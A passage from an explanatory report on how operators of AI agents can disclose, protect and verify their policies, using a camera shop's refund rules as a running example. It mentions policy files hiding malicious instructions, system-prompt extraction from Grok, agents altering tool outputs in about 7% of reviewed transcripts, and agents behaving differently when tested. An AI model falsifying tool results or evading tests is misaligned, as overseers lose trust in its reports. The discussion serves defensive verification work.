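Models also differ in how they respond to a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their search tool couldn't answer. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted this 24.4% of the time on average. An instruction in the prompt raised the figure to 32.3%, while a refusal from the tool raised it to 83.7%. For the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction raised the figure from 1.4% to 17.3%, while the refusal raised it only to 3.2%. An operator should therefore give the rule in both the prompt and the tool's response, and test the combination again when it changes models.

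Palumbo and colleagues gave all their agents the written policy, and in half the runs a policy engine also blocked violations and explained why. With the engine, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse. The test can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the block.

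Their test with a system for assessing drug safety is a clearer example of agents recovering from blocked requests. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without the engine, they made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs. When the engine blocked these requests, the agents read the feedback, asked for approval and tried again. All 15 runs with the engine still ended with the right answer, and took 67 seconds on average instead of 59.

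An engine could also suggest a permitted alternative. Sankar and colleagues used software to search for alternatives in 252 cases where the agent had supplied a wrong detail. The software found a permitted alternative in 88 of them, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund back to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so nobody knows how agents would have used the suggestions.

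The evidence on agents' behaviour therefore covers refusals that give reasons and policies written in prompts, but not the formats for delivering the rules.

| Design | What exists | Results on whether agents comply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Cards | Format, checking program, example cards | None reported |
| agent-permissions.json | Format, software library, file generator | None reported |
| Morrison's download at session start | Draft and a partly built server | None, since no agent session has used it |
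| Salesforce's policies | Working preview | None in the documentation |
| Refusals with reasons | Several research prototypes | Fewer repeated refusals, uncertain gains in finished tasks |

### Ambiguous and conflicting rules

Turning an English policy into code can change what it allows. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules from the τ²-bench policies and checked them by hand. Two were stricter than the English, and those two stopped 164 calls. An agent that had read only the written policy couldn't have predicted those refusals.

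A clear rule can also be useless to an agent that lacks the facts needed to follow it. The shop's agent, for example, couldn't apply the fraud trigger without the customer's refund history. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) collects cases where an ordinary-looking action breaks a company's policy because of something the agent can't see, such as a recipient's true identity.

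When rules from different organisations conflict, Morrison's draft applies the strictest one. This is a safe default for security, but it can lead an agent to break the law. Suppose a shop has one rule that blocks refunds after ten days and another, for EU customers, that allows them for fourteen. On day twelve, the agent would apply the ten-day rule and refuse an EU customer a refund that the law requires. The shop needs to fix the ten-day rule, or at least tell the agent which rule has priority.

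### Rules that change during a session

Suppose a customer starts a chat about a $180 refund. The agent has read the $200 rule, so it promises to pay her at once. Ten minutes later, the shop lowers the limit to $150. The engine now holds the payment, so the agent can't keep its promise.

According to Salesforce's documentation, policy changes don't reach chats already open, so users have to start a new one. In Morrison's design, the server notifies the agent's software, which downloads the new rules and replaces the old set in a single step. Each update has a higher number than the last, and the software rejects lower numbers so that an attacker can't bring back old rules by resending an old notice.

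Even with instant updates, the agent has already made its promise. For a rule like this one, the shop could simply apply the version that was in force when the chat began. An urgent fix for fraud may have to apply immediately, and then the version number in the engine's reply at least lets the agent tell the customer that the rule has just changed. (Proving that the engine really applied that version is a separate problem.)

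### False policies

If agents obey policy files, some people will write false ones. Marro and colleagues warn that a website could hide malicious instructions in its action guidelines, and advise developers to treat the whole file as untrusted. Morrison describes a similar attack in which an attacker adds a file to a shared software project, and the file names a policy server the attacker controls. The draft puts the DNS check first because changing an organisation's DNS record is much harder than adding a file to a project.

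The shop could protect its agent by letting a website's file restrict what the agent does on that site, but never authorise anything new. A false restriction might then stop the agent from tracking a parcel, which would be a minor inconvenience. An instruction in the file to enter a customer's card number would have no effect. The shop should also check any interface the file points to, because a false address could lead the agent to send customers' details to a stranger.

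### Voluntary compliance

Nothing in agent-permissions.json forces an agent to obey it. Robots.txt has the same weakness but has still been useful for three decades. The big search engines generally follow it because they need good relations with the sites they list. Companies that try to collect as much data as possible often ignore it. Marro and colleagues conclude that such a file can't create good incentives, but can help organisations cooperate if they already want to.

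They expect agent developers to comply because sites would be less likely to block agents that do. If popular software for building agents checked the file by default, developers would have to choose to ignore it. It is plausible that a courier or a shop would be less likely to block compliant agents, because it gains when agents can use its site easily. This is less plausible for a news site that depends on advertising, because even an agent that follows the rules doesn't look at the adverts.

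A site can also write rules that benefit itself and harm the visitor. It might forbid agents to compare prices, or to click the button that cancels a subscription. A customer who sent her agent to cancel would then still be subscribed, and might not know why. If the agent obeys such a rule, it should tell her that the site doesn't let agents cancel, so she can do it herself.

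## Disclosing a sensitive policy in part or to selected parties

A policy file that anyone can download suits the camera shop's refund window, but not its fraud trigger or price floor. For those, the shop can release a rule in stages, limit what it explains after a refusal, send particular clauses to particular partners, or show everything to an examiner who keeps it confidential.

### Trust negotiation

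Researchers were already working on staged release in 2001, for strangers who want to do business online but each want some proof before sharing anything private. In automated trust negotiation, the two parties' software exchanges digital credentials a few at a time, starting with the least sensitive. A digital credential is a signed statement about a person that others can check, such as an employer's confirmation that the person works there.

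*A Unified Scheme for Resource Protection in Automated Trust Negotiation* (Yu and Winslett, 2003) gives the example of Alice, who is ordering medicine from an online pharmacy for the first time. The pharmacy wants her prescription and a credit card. Before she sends either, Alice wants to see its pharmacy licence and proof that it belongs to the Better Business Bureau. Each has to learn what the other requires, so they exchange policies as well as credentials.

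The policies can be sensitive too. Yu and Winslett imagine an online shop that gives a discount to employees of its business partners. Showing the rule to everyone who asks for the discount would also reveal who the partners are. Trivellato, Zannone and Etalle (2012), in *GEM*, add that a forger can learn from a leaked rule which credentials to fake.

*Limiting the Disclosure of Access Control Policies during Automated Trust Negotiation* (Seamons, Winslett and Yu, 2001) proposed two strategies. The first never shows policies directly. It runs quickly, but people may hand over more credentials than the decision needs. The second shows each side every relevant policy it has earned the right to see, so people may hand over fewer credentials. A company that keeps its rules secret may therefore collect more private information about its customers.

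*Privacy-Preserving Trust Management Mechanisms from Private Matching Schemes* (Farràs, Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia, 2013) describes TrustBuilder, a negotiation system that also works step by step. TrustBuilder releases sensitive policies and credentials only after the two sides have established some trust, and it releases only policies relevant to the negotiation.

### A trade discount in four messages

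Suppose the camera shop gives a discount to people who work for its suppliers. It wants to hide the list of suppliers because one of them, a drone maker, hasn't announced that it will sell through the shop. The policy has three parts.

| Part of the policy | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| The buyer must show proof of employment | Anyone |
| Her employer must be on the supplier list | Nobody outside the shop |
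| The discount is 15%, on up to two items a year | Anyone who qualifies for it |

Ana works for the lens maker and sends her own agent to buy a camera. She doesn't want strangers to know where she works, so her agent will show proof of employment only to registered retailers.

1. Ana's agent asks for the trade discount and states its condition.
2. The shop's agent sends a retailer's certificate and the public part of its policy: "Show proof of employment. Condition C7 also applies, and its text is confidential."
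3. Ana's agent checks the certificate and sends a credential signed by the lens maker.
4. The shop's software finds the lens maker on its list. The shop's agent grants the discount and tells Ana's agent the terms.

Ana sees the terms only after she has met the condition for seeing them, and she never sees the list. In Yu and Winslett's notation, the shop's policy would be:

```
discount : P
terms : P
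P ↔ proof of employment ∧ C7
C7 ↔ the employer is on the supplier list
P : true
C7 : false
```

A colon means that someone must satisfy the rule on the right to get the item on the left. A double arrow gives the content of a rule. Everyone satisfies the rule "true" and nobody satisfies "false", so anyone can read P but nobody can read C7, which still applies.

In an earlier scheme by Seamons and colleagues, anyone who satisfied one layer of a policy could see the next. If the shop had used this scheme, a buyer with proof of any job might have been able to read the supplier list.

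Ana can see from the label "C7" that part of the rule is missing. Yu and Winslett illustrate why this matters with the example of a bank that lends to any customer who isn't on its list of bad customers. If the bank deleted the secret condition from the policy it shows applicants, an applicant could show her customer ID and believe she had qualified when she hadn't. If she can see that a hidden condition exists, she knows to wait for the bank's decision. Under California's SB 53, readers get a similar warning when a developer redacts a safety document.

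In *Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation*, Yu, Winslett and Seamons call the order and types of messages the "protocol". Each side also has a strategy for deciding what to disclose and when to stop. Ana's agent stated its condition at once, but a more guarded agent could have waited until the shop asked for something.

### What a request gives away

A request for a credential can expose the rule behind it. Yu and Winslett describe a website that asks for an employee ID from Microsoft or IBM before it shows a project's documents. Anyone who sees the request can guess that the two companies are working together. The site would reveal less by asking for any employee ID and checking the employer afterwards, as the camera shop did. But then someone from a third company may disclose where she works and still not get the documents.

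Some rules are too revealing to mention at all. In another of their examples, Alice lets a licensed social worker read her medical record. A stranger who learned of that rule might infer that she has a mental or emotional problem. Yu and Winslett suggest that Alice send the social worker the rule along with her written permission, so that the clinic never has to show the rule to a stranger. The camera shop could similarly ask its suppliers to tell their own staff about the discount.

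The outcome of a request can also reveal the rule. If an employee of the drone maker asks for the discount and gets it, she has confirmed the unannounced deal without seeing the list. *Preventing attribute information leakage in automated trust negotiation* (2005) warns that access policies alone can't stop people from inferring sensitive information in ways like this.

When a condition is completely hidden, the visitor doesn't know which credentials to show. To succeed whenever possible, the visitor's agent would have to send every credential it was free to share, which for Alice might include her library card and high school diploma. Yu and Winslett instead accept that some negotiations will fail even though the visitor qualifies. This protects Alice's privacy, but she may never find out that she qualified for the discount.

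### When neither side will go first

Suppose Ana's agent will show proof of employment only to an authorised dealer in the lens maker's products. The shop is one, but it shows its dealer agreement only to people who have proved they work for a supplier. Each would accept the other's document, but neither will go first. *Privacy enhanced automated trust negotiation*, a dissertation, identifies circular demands like this as one reason negotiations fail unnecessarily. The simplest solutions are for one side to relax its condition, or for both to show their documents to someone they both trust.

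Encryption can help the two sides look for another combination of documents before either shows anything. In Farràs and colleagues' method, each possible combination has a number. For example, if Ana would show combination 3 or 7 and the shop would accept 7 or 9, combination 7 suits both.

1. Ana's software builds a polynomial that equals zero at her numbers: p(x) = (x − 3)(x − 7). It sends the coefficients in encrypted form.
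2. For each number b that the shop accepts, its software picks a random number r and calculates r × p(b) + b, without decrypting anything.
3. Ana's software decrypts the results. For 7, p(7) is zero, so the result is 7. For 9, p(9) is 12, so the result is 12r + 9, which is meaningless to her because she doesn't know r.

Ana learns that combination 7 would work and that the shop accepts one other, but not which. The shop doesn't learn her options at this stage. It can attach to each number the documents it would show in return. The method assumes that both sides follow the instructions, and a buyer who listed combinations she couldn't provide might learn more of the shop's policy. It also doesn't specify who should show their documents first once they have agreed on a combination.

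Circular references between companies' rules are easier to handle. In Trivellato and colleagues' example, a hospital opens some records to members of a research project. One company's list of members includes everyone on its partners' lists, and one of those partners includes everyone on the first company's list, so each could wait forever for the other's answer. Under GEM, every request has an identifier, so the first company recognises its own request when it comes back. The companies then exchange the names they have until no new ones appear. The hospital gets the names without seeing the companies' rules, but this works only because the companies are willing to share their answers.

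### Feedback on a refusal

A customer who has just been refused a refund wants to know what would change the answer. Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell designed a system called Know for this situation and described it in *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (2004).

Know has a meta-policy that governs what people may learn about its main policy. Know represents rules as decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions. Each route through a chart to "allow" is a set of conditions that would get a request approved. Cost functions help Know choose which routes to suggest from those the meta-policy lets it reveal.

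Suppose a customer returns a $190 lens and a $50 filter together, and the total triggers the camera shop's $200 check, which puts her refund on hold. The choice might look like this, with invented scores for the burden on her.

| What would get her paid | Burden | May the agent suggest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter and return only the lens | 1 | No, because it would help reveal the limit |
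| Take both items to a branch for inspection | 3 | Yes |
| Wait for staff to approve the refund | 5 | Yes |

The agent would suggest the branch. If the customer lived far away, that option might score 9, and the agent would tell her to wait instead. The meta-policy takes priority, so the agent never mentions the first option, however useful it would be to her. The secret limit therefore disadvantages an honest customer who would happily have kept the filter.

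### Ten answers and 1,024 possibilities

Feedback that reveals little in one conversation can reveal a lot over several. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so *n* answers can distinguish between 2ⁿ values, or 1,024 values with ten answers.

Suppose a cheat knows only that the shop's limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. He asks the agent whether refunds of various sizes would go to staff.

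| Question | Amount | Goes to staff? | Possible limits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $513 | Yes | 512 |
| 2 | $257 | Yes | 256 |
| 3 | $129 | No | 128 |
| 4 | $193 | No | 64 |
| 5 | $225 | Yes | 32 |
| 6 | $209 | Yes | 16 |
| 7 | $201 | Yes | 8 |
| 8 | $197 | No | 4 |
| 9 | $199 | No | 2 |
| 10 | $200 | No | 1 |

The agent never stated the limit, but he now knows it is $200. He could have cheated after the third of the ten answers, which showed that $129 would go through.

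The shop can make this harder by having its agent refuse hypothetical questions about the limit. The cheat would then have to buy and return something for every answer, and a fourth refund within 60 days would set off the fraud trigger. He could still use several accounts or share answers with other people, so the shop would need to watch for patterns across accounts.

Using the same explanation for several causes also helps. "A colleague needs to check this refund" could follow a large claim, a damaged parcel or a random inspection. With random inspections, a held refund no longer proves that the amount was over the limit, although an immediate payment still proves that it wasn't. The agent must also not leave only the fraud-triggered refusals unexplained, because its silence would then identify them.

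### Private rules and published statements

An organisation can also keep its reasoning private and publish only the conclusions that others need. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes a system in which an agent has to justify each action with a bundle of policy statements from the organisations concerned. The bundle must include the shared rules that everyone has agreed to, and each statement must come from its stated author. Anyone who receives the bundle can check it and will reach the same verdict.

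In their case study, a data scientist, Amy, wants to know how many patients a hospital has. The hospital counts them itself, decides that the total isn't sensitive, and publishes a statement allowing her to read the total. She learns what the hospital decided but not why. The lens maker could protect its $340 price floor the same way, by signing a statement that the shop may sell the lens to Ana for $350.

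Every case needs a new statement, so the hospital also publishes a general rule that lets organisations it highly trusts, such as the research institute SURF, authorise certain work on its behalf. The rule reveals more of the hospital's policy, but SURF no longer has to wait for permission.

The hospital sends a more sensitive statement, which names three patients, only to SURF. SURF has to read the names because it must check that each patient has consented. Esterhuyse and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in JustAct stops SURF from forwarding the names to someone else. To prevent that, the hospital would need a contract or would have to leave the names out.

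Because JustAct can't compel anyone to answer by a deadline, it also lets an organisation disguise a refusal as a delay. Esterhuyse and colleagues count this as a benefit for privacy. But it is a serious drawback for someone waiting for permission, because she can't challenge a refusal she doesn't know about.

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) controls disclosure before two agents exchange a message. Each user registers her agent with a central provider, along with a contact policy that lists which agents it may deal with and how often. When Ana's agent tries to contact the shop's agent, the provider checks both contact policies and whether any permitted contacts remain. If the check succeeds, the provider sends Ana's agent signed details of the shop's agent.

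Avizheh and colleagues say this step is meant to provide authenticated information about the other agent's identity and policies. But the details they list are the other agent's identity, network address and cryptographic keys, not its contact list. The agents exchange their limits on messages and time when they connect. If one allows 20 messages and the other 12, the limit is 12.

A stranger therefore can't get the shop agent's details from the provider, let alone the agent's limits. But the provider holds the contact policies and sees who tries to reach whom. Avizheh and colleagues assume that the provider follows the rules but might try to learn from what it sees, and they don't analyse how much it could learn.

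### Older methods and language models

Trust negotiation, Know, private matching and GEM all predate language-model agents, so their designers could assume that software would release exactly what the rules permit. The agents in JustAct's case study followed scripts. Avizheh and colleagues designed MAGIQ for agents that use language models, proved its security properties and measured its overhead. But a proof about messages and keys can't show whether a model will keep a clause confidential after reading it.

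A hidden clause, like a password, is therefore safest in software outside the model. In Ana's case, ordinary software would hold the supplier list and tell the shop's agent only whether she qualified. The gateway could also tell the agent that staff must check a refund without revealing the $200 limit, but the agent then couldn't warn a customer about the check in advance. Withholding the information from the agent is probably worthwhile for the supplier list, which it rarely needs, but less clearly so for the refund limit.

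### Showing everything to an examiner

Some governed parties will never qualify to see a policy, but someone else can read it on their behalf. By law, some policies already go to regulators and government buyers in confidence, and Lin and colleagues propose independent certification of system prompts.

| Examiner | What it can do about a bad rule | Why it may not help the governed party |
|---|---|---|
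| Regulator | Order a change or impose a fine, where the law allows | It may have no power over a rule that is unfair but legal |
| Business buyer | Refuse to buy, or demand a change in the contract | The rule may suit the buyer and harm its workers or customers |
| Independent certifier | Withhold its certificate | It may depend on fees from the company it examines |

Disclosing a policy to a business buyer is the least reliable substitute for disclosing it to the people it governs. A delivery company that buys job-allocation software might read the whole policy under a confidentiality agreement and welcome a rule that penalises couriers for taking breaks.

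Under Lin and colleagues' proposal, developers would submit their prompts before release, and auditors would check them against shared standards on matters such as manipulation, conflicts of interest and fairness. A prompt that passed could earn a certificate. If a prompt failed, its developer would get a detailed report and advice on fixing it. The public could look up a product's certification status.

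A customer would gain some assurance without having to read anything. For example, a competent auditor would have objected to the camera shop's regulator ban. The customer could also choose a certified shop over an uncertified one, although she would need to know whether the uncertified shop had failed certification or never applied for it.

With only a certificate, she still wouldn't know what the rules said or whether one had affected her, so she couldn't use it to plan a purchase or argue that the fraud trigger misjudged her. The certificate might not even cover the rule she cares about, because Lin and colleagues' method excludes a product's core logic. For example, the audit would cover a warning against storing sensitive information, but not the instruction to store users' preferences that the warning is attached to. She would also have to trust that the shop hadn't changed its prompt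 since the audit.

Esterhuyse and colleagues point out that the owner of a private statement must trust the auditor to keep it secret, and everyone else must trust the auditor to judge it correctly. If the shop picks and pays its own auditor, the shop will readily trust it, but customers have less reason to. An auditor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. Lin and colleagues note that auditing often lacks clear, enforceable standards. It would help if a public body assigned the auditors and consumer groups had a say in the standards.

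Certifiers should give users the benefit of the doubt, so they should not copy the unanimous vote of three experts that Lin and colleagues required in their own audit. If each expert independently recognises a harmful clause 90% of the time, all three will recognise it only 73% of the time (0.9³), so 27% of harmful clauses would pass. If two votes were enough to reject a clause, fewer than 3% would pass.

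A certificate is more useful if it describes the examination instead of only displaying a badge. The camera shop's might read: "In May 2026 we read all six of the shop's policies on refunds, cancellations and prices, and tested 500 conversations. The shop paid us, but a consumer body chose us. We found no instruction to hide customers' legal rights. We did not check whether the fraud rule treats honest customers fairly." The last sentence would let a customer under review know that the certificate doesn't establish whether the fraud rule is fair, without revealing what triggers the rule.

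## Checking that the disclosed policy is the one in force

Even an accurate-looking policy page is of little use to a customer if the shop applies something else. She needs answers to three separate questions:

- Is this the text that the system loaded?
- Had the system loaded it when it made the decision about her?
- Did the system follow it?

Even an honest company might publish an outdated version of its policy, change a rule an hour after a user's chat, or write a rule that its model doesn't follow.

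### What Grok's change log revealed

At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, somebody edited the instructions of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the statement in which xAI called the edit unauthorised and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit got around xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit in February, when Grok briefly censored responses about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation, according to the Future of Life Institute.

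Grok's antisemitic posts in July were a harder test of the published prompts. Neumann and colleagues reproduce several edits that xAI made that week to the prompt for its "Ask Grok" feature.

| Date | What xAI deleted | What xAI added |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | An instruction not to shy away from well-substantiated claims that are politically incorrect | |
| July 12 | | Permission to be politically incorrect if the response is well substantiated |
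| July 15 | A line about dry humour and being "okay with vulgarity" | An instruction to rely on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok |

Readers of the log can see that xAI restored, in different words, much of a rule it had deleted three days earlier. They can also match some edits to xAI's explanations. For example, xAI said on July 15 that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when asked what it thought, and Willison (2025) identified the line about independent analysis as the most relevant change.

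But the log didn't contain the instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's account, in which a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 brought "deprecated instructions" back into use for 16 hours. (Neumann and colleagues call this another unauthorised change, but xAI's account blames the update.) Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes one of these instructions, which told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Anyone who consulted the log on July 8 therefore wouldn't have seen the instructions then in force.

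xAI was copying its prompts into the public collection by hand, and Willison suggested making the collection update automatically. That would help with ordinary edits. It might not have caught the July failure, because the old instructions came in through other code.

The dates in such a log don't prove when a change was made, because Git, the software behind GitHub, lets whoever records the change choose its date. Willison openly back-dates each entry in his collection of Claude's prompts to the day Anthropic published the text, but a company could back-date entries dishonestly.

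Asking the model isn't a reliable check either. In July 2025 a subscriber asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and was refused. Grok then agreed that it had instructions not to reveal the prompt. Willison later noted that the refusal may have been a display bug. Another user got Grok to print a prompt, but Willison couldn't tell whether it was Heavy's own or one Heavy had found on the web.

### Omissions and policy drift

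A published prompt can be accurate and still leave out important rules. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's published prompts didn't include the descriptions of Claude's tools. They were still missing in April 2026, when Willison asked Claude for them and got a list of 23 tools (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). In September he came across the unpublished block about ending abusive conversations, which suggests that the omission has continued.

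Policy drift is a growing, often unintended difference between the documented policy and the one applied. Suppose the camera shop extends its refund window to 45 days for Christmas and updates the help page, but nobody updates the agent's prompt. A customer who has read the help page will expect a refund on day 35, but the agent will follow its prompt and refuse.

Companies can reduce drift by recording changes to a rule and its description together. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would silently interfere with some of Claude's answers to people developing advanced language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected that the model would be secretly giving worse answers. Users could read about the rule but couldn't tell when it had affected them, so they couldn't check whether Anthropic was following it. Anthropic backed down after researchers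 protested. The change log in a later Anthropic system card records revisions to both the safeguard, which now passes such requests to an Opus model, and its description.

### Committing to a rule without revealing it

The camera shop can use a hash commitment to prove later that it didn't invent a secret rule after a customer complained. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a string.

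Suppose the shop adopts its $200 check on May 20.

1. It writes down the exact rule: "Send refunds above $200 to a person."
2. It picks a random value, *r*, which is 256 bits long.
3. It calculates c = SHA-256(r ‖ rule). SHA-256 is a common hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.
4. It publishes *c* somewhere it can't alter later, such as a newspaper, and keeps *r* and the rule private.
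5. In July a customer claims that the shop made up the rule to delay her refund. The shop gives *r* and the rule to a mediator, who repeats the calculation and gets *c*.

If the shop had since changed $200 to $150, the mediator's result wouldn't match.

The random value *r* stops people from finding the rule by guessing. Without it, a cheat who knew the wording and suspected a limit of at most $1,024 could hash all 1,024 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. That would be easier than asking the agent ten questions. With *r* included, the cheat would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ random values. The shop needs a new *r* for each version. Otherwise, going back to an old rule would produce the old *c*, which would reveal that the old rule was back.

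The commitment proves that the shop had this text by May 20. But a dishonest shop could commit to two different rules and later open whichever one suited it, so it should publish one numbered commitment for each version. The shop might also refuse to open a commitment. The mediator should then probably assume that the hidden text would hurt the shop's case, as courts sometimes do when someone destroys evidence.

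Real prompts are slightly harder to commit to because parts of them change. For example, the published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a placeholder that software replaces with the current date. The shop should commit to the template and state what may fill each placeholder.

None of this proves that the shop's system loaded the rule. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues give the example of US voting machines. Officials tested and certified one version of the software, but many jurisdictions then used an uncertified update.

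### Attesting what a machine loaded

Some computers have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that protects a program even from the person running the machine. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program inside, a process called attestation. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an agent's answers had gone through a particular safety filter.

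1. The developer loads an open-source program containing the filter into the enclave, and the hardware records the program's hash.
2. The developer adds the private agent, which can include a confidential prompt.
3. When a user asks a question, the program runs the agent and applies the filter. The hardware then signs a statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the question and answer.
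4. The user checks the signature and compares both hashes with her own calculations.

The researchers tried altering the filter, the signed statement and the answer. The user's check caught all 210 attempts.

Running inside the enclave made the filters and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though that was still only about $140 a month, compared with about $8.

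As built, this system doesn't prove which prompt the agent had, because the developer adds the agent after the hardware has recorded the program's hash. The camera shop could fix that by having the open-source program calculate *c* from the prompt and its random value as it loads them, and include the result in the signed statement. A customer could then confirm, without reading the prompt, that the agent answering her was using the text the shop committed to in May.

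Even then, she wouldn't know whether the agent followed the text. The safety filter that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and because its code is public, a dishonest developer can practise getting around it. The researchers warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

The model also ran outside the enclave, on servers reached over the internet. The statement can therefore cover what the agent sent to the model but not any hidden text that the model's developer added. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that large models are hard to run inside an enclave because enclaves have much less computing power than the graphics chips that normally run them. It proposes keeping the checks in the enclave and sending the heavy calculations to an untrusted chip.

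Companies that pass requests between a shop and a model are another weak point. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts such a go-between in an enclave and has the customer's software check it before sending anything. The paper acknowledges that researchers have broken enclaves before. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of requests and outputs, which distinguish changes the customer accepted from unauthorised ones.

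### Proving that a decision followed a hidden rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Kroll and colleagues suggested using such proofs for automated decisions. A company would publish separate commitments to its rule, the facts of the case and the decision, then prove that applying the rule to the facts gives the decision. If every customer's proof refers to the same committed rule, the company can't have made up a special rule for one of them. A court could still order the company to open the commitments later.

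The shop's $200 check is simple enough to work through. A plain hash is awkward for this, so the shop uses a commitment that allows arithmetic:

C = N·G + r·H

Here *N* is the secret limit in whole dollars, *r* is a random value, and *G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. The shop publishes *C*. When it holds a $240 refund, it has to prove that *N* is at most 239.

1. Anyone can calculate 239·G − C, which is a commitment to 239 − N. The customer doesn't know it, but the hidden number is 39.
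2. The shop attaches a range proof, which shows that the hidden number is between 0 and 2³² − 1.
3. If the limit were really $300, the hidden number would be −61. Negative numbers wrap round to enormous ones in this arithmetic, so the shop couldn't produce a valid proof.

The customer learns only that the limit is below $240, which she could have worked out from an honest explanation of the hold.

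Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built and measured a system that uses the same kind of arithmetic. One agent proves to another that a client's share order is within a known limit without revealing the amount, whereas in the shop's case the limit is secret and the amount is known. Making a proof took 6.2 milliseconds on one ordinary processor, checking it took 1.0 milliseconds, and the proof was 608 bytes. Computing time and proof size are therefore no obstacle for a rule this simple.

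A harder problem is that a valid proof can rest on a false fact. The customer knows her refund was $240, but the fraud trigger depends on a count of refunds that the shop supplies. If the shop's records wrongly list four refunds, the proof will be valid but the decision will be wrong. Gopalakrishna proposes combining the proof with an enclave's attestation that a particular program read the value from the company's records, but has tested this only with a mock attestation service. The attestation would not catch errors in the records.

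Other proposals apply the same idea more widely. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) turns a policy into a set of equations and has the agent prove that its next action satisfies them. One equation checks that the agent's clearance is at least as high as the data's classification. The paper's overhead figures come from simulation. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system for governments that lets the public check that secret records comply with secret rules and that nobody has back-dated them.

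All these methods work much better for fixed rules than for a language model's reading of a prompt. Checking whether $240 is more than $200 takes one subtraction, and there is only one right answer. A model's reply takes billions of calculations, so proving how it was produced takes far more computation, and Gopalakrishna's system excludes such proofs. Faster proofs would still establish only that this model produced this reply from this prompt. If the prompt said "be generous to loyal customers", no calculation could prove that refusing a loyal customer's request was generous.

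Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a dishonest shop could also rerun its agent until it refused a refund, then prove that the refusal came from the agent. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose generating all the random choices from one starting number, the seed, which the company can't control. The shop could create the seed by combining a number it committed to in advance with one the customer picks. The same method would let the shop prove that its inspections were random.

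### Recording what the agent did

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) explicitly distinguishes proof that an agent had permission to pay $240 from proof that it made the payment. *Proof of Execution* (2026) tries to link the two by tying an action's authorisation, effects and history together in one record that others can check. Its guarantees depend on the gateway and the recording software being sound and on the record being complete.

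Hua and colleagues propose a scheme in which a company publishes hashes of its promises on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can rewrite, and deposits funds to back them. After each tool call, software signs a hash of the agent's record so far and sends it to the customer. If she thinks the agent broke a promise, she files a claim with a small bond, and the company has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. A missing or altered record counts against the company.

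Such records can't come from the agent alone. The investigation of OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

Recording added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call and cost less than a cent per session. Across three sets of tests, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. In simulated customer service, it did so in only 16% to 19%, because customers gave consent in ordinary conversation, which the software couldn't recognize as formal approval. When the researchers gave the agent a tool for recording consent, detection rose to between 58% and 63% in customer service and to 79.8% overall. With this tool, the system also raised false alarms in 7.4% of runs without a violation.

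The method works only for rules that software can check, such as a limit on payments. It also assumes that the company installed the recording software honestly. If an action never passes through that software, it will be missing from the customer's record, even though the rest of the record is accurate.

### Testing from outside

A tester needs no cooperation from the company. She can pose as a customer, ask questions that should trigger a rule, and count how often the agent breaks it.

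If an agent breaks a rule in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one breach in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When *p* is 2%, 149 tests give a 95% chance of seeing a breach. When *p* is 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 tests. If a certifier tests 500 conversations and sees no breach, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.6% in conversations like those.

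The tests have to be independent and resemble real use. If the agent misbehaves only in long chats, 149 short chats will miss it, and 149 rewordings of the same question are worth little more than one test. The company could also treat testers differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

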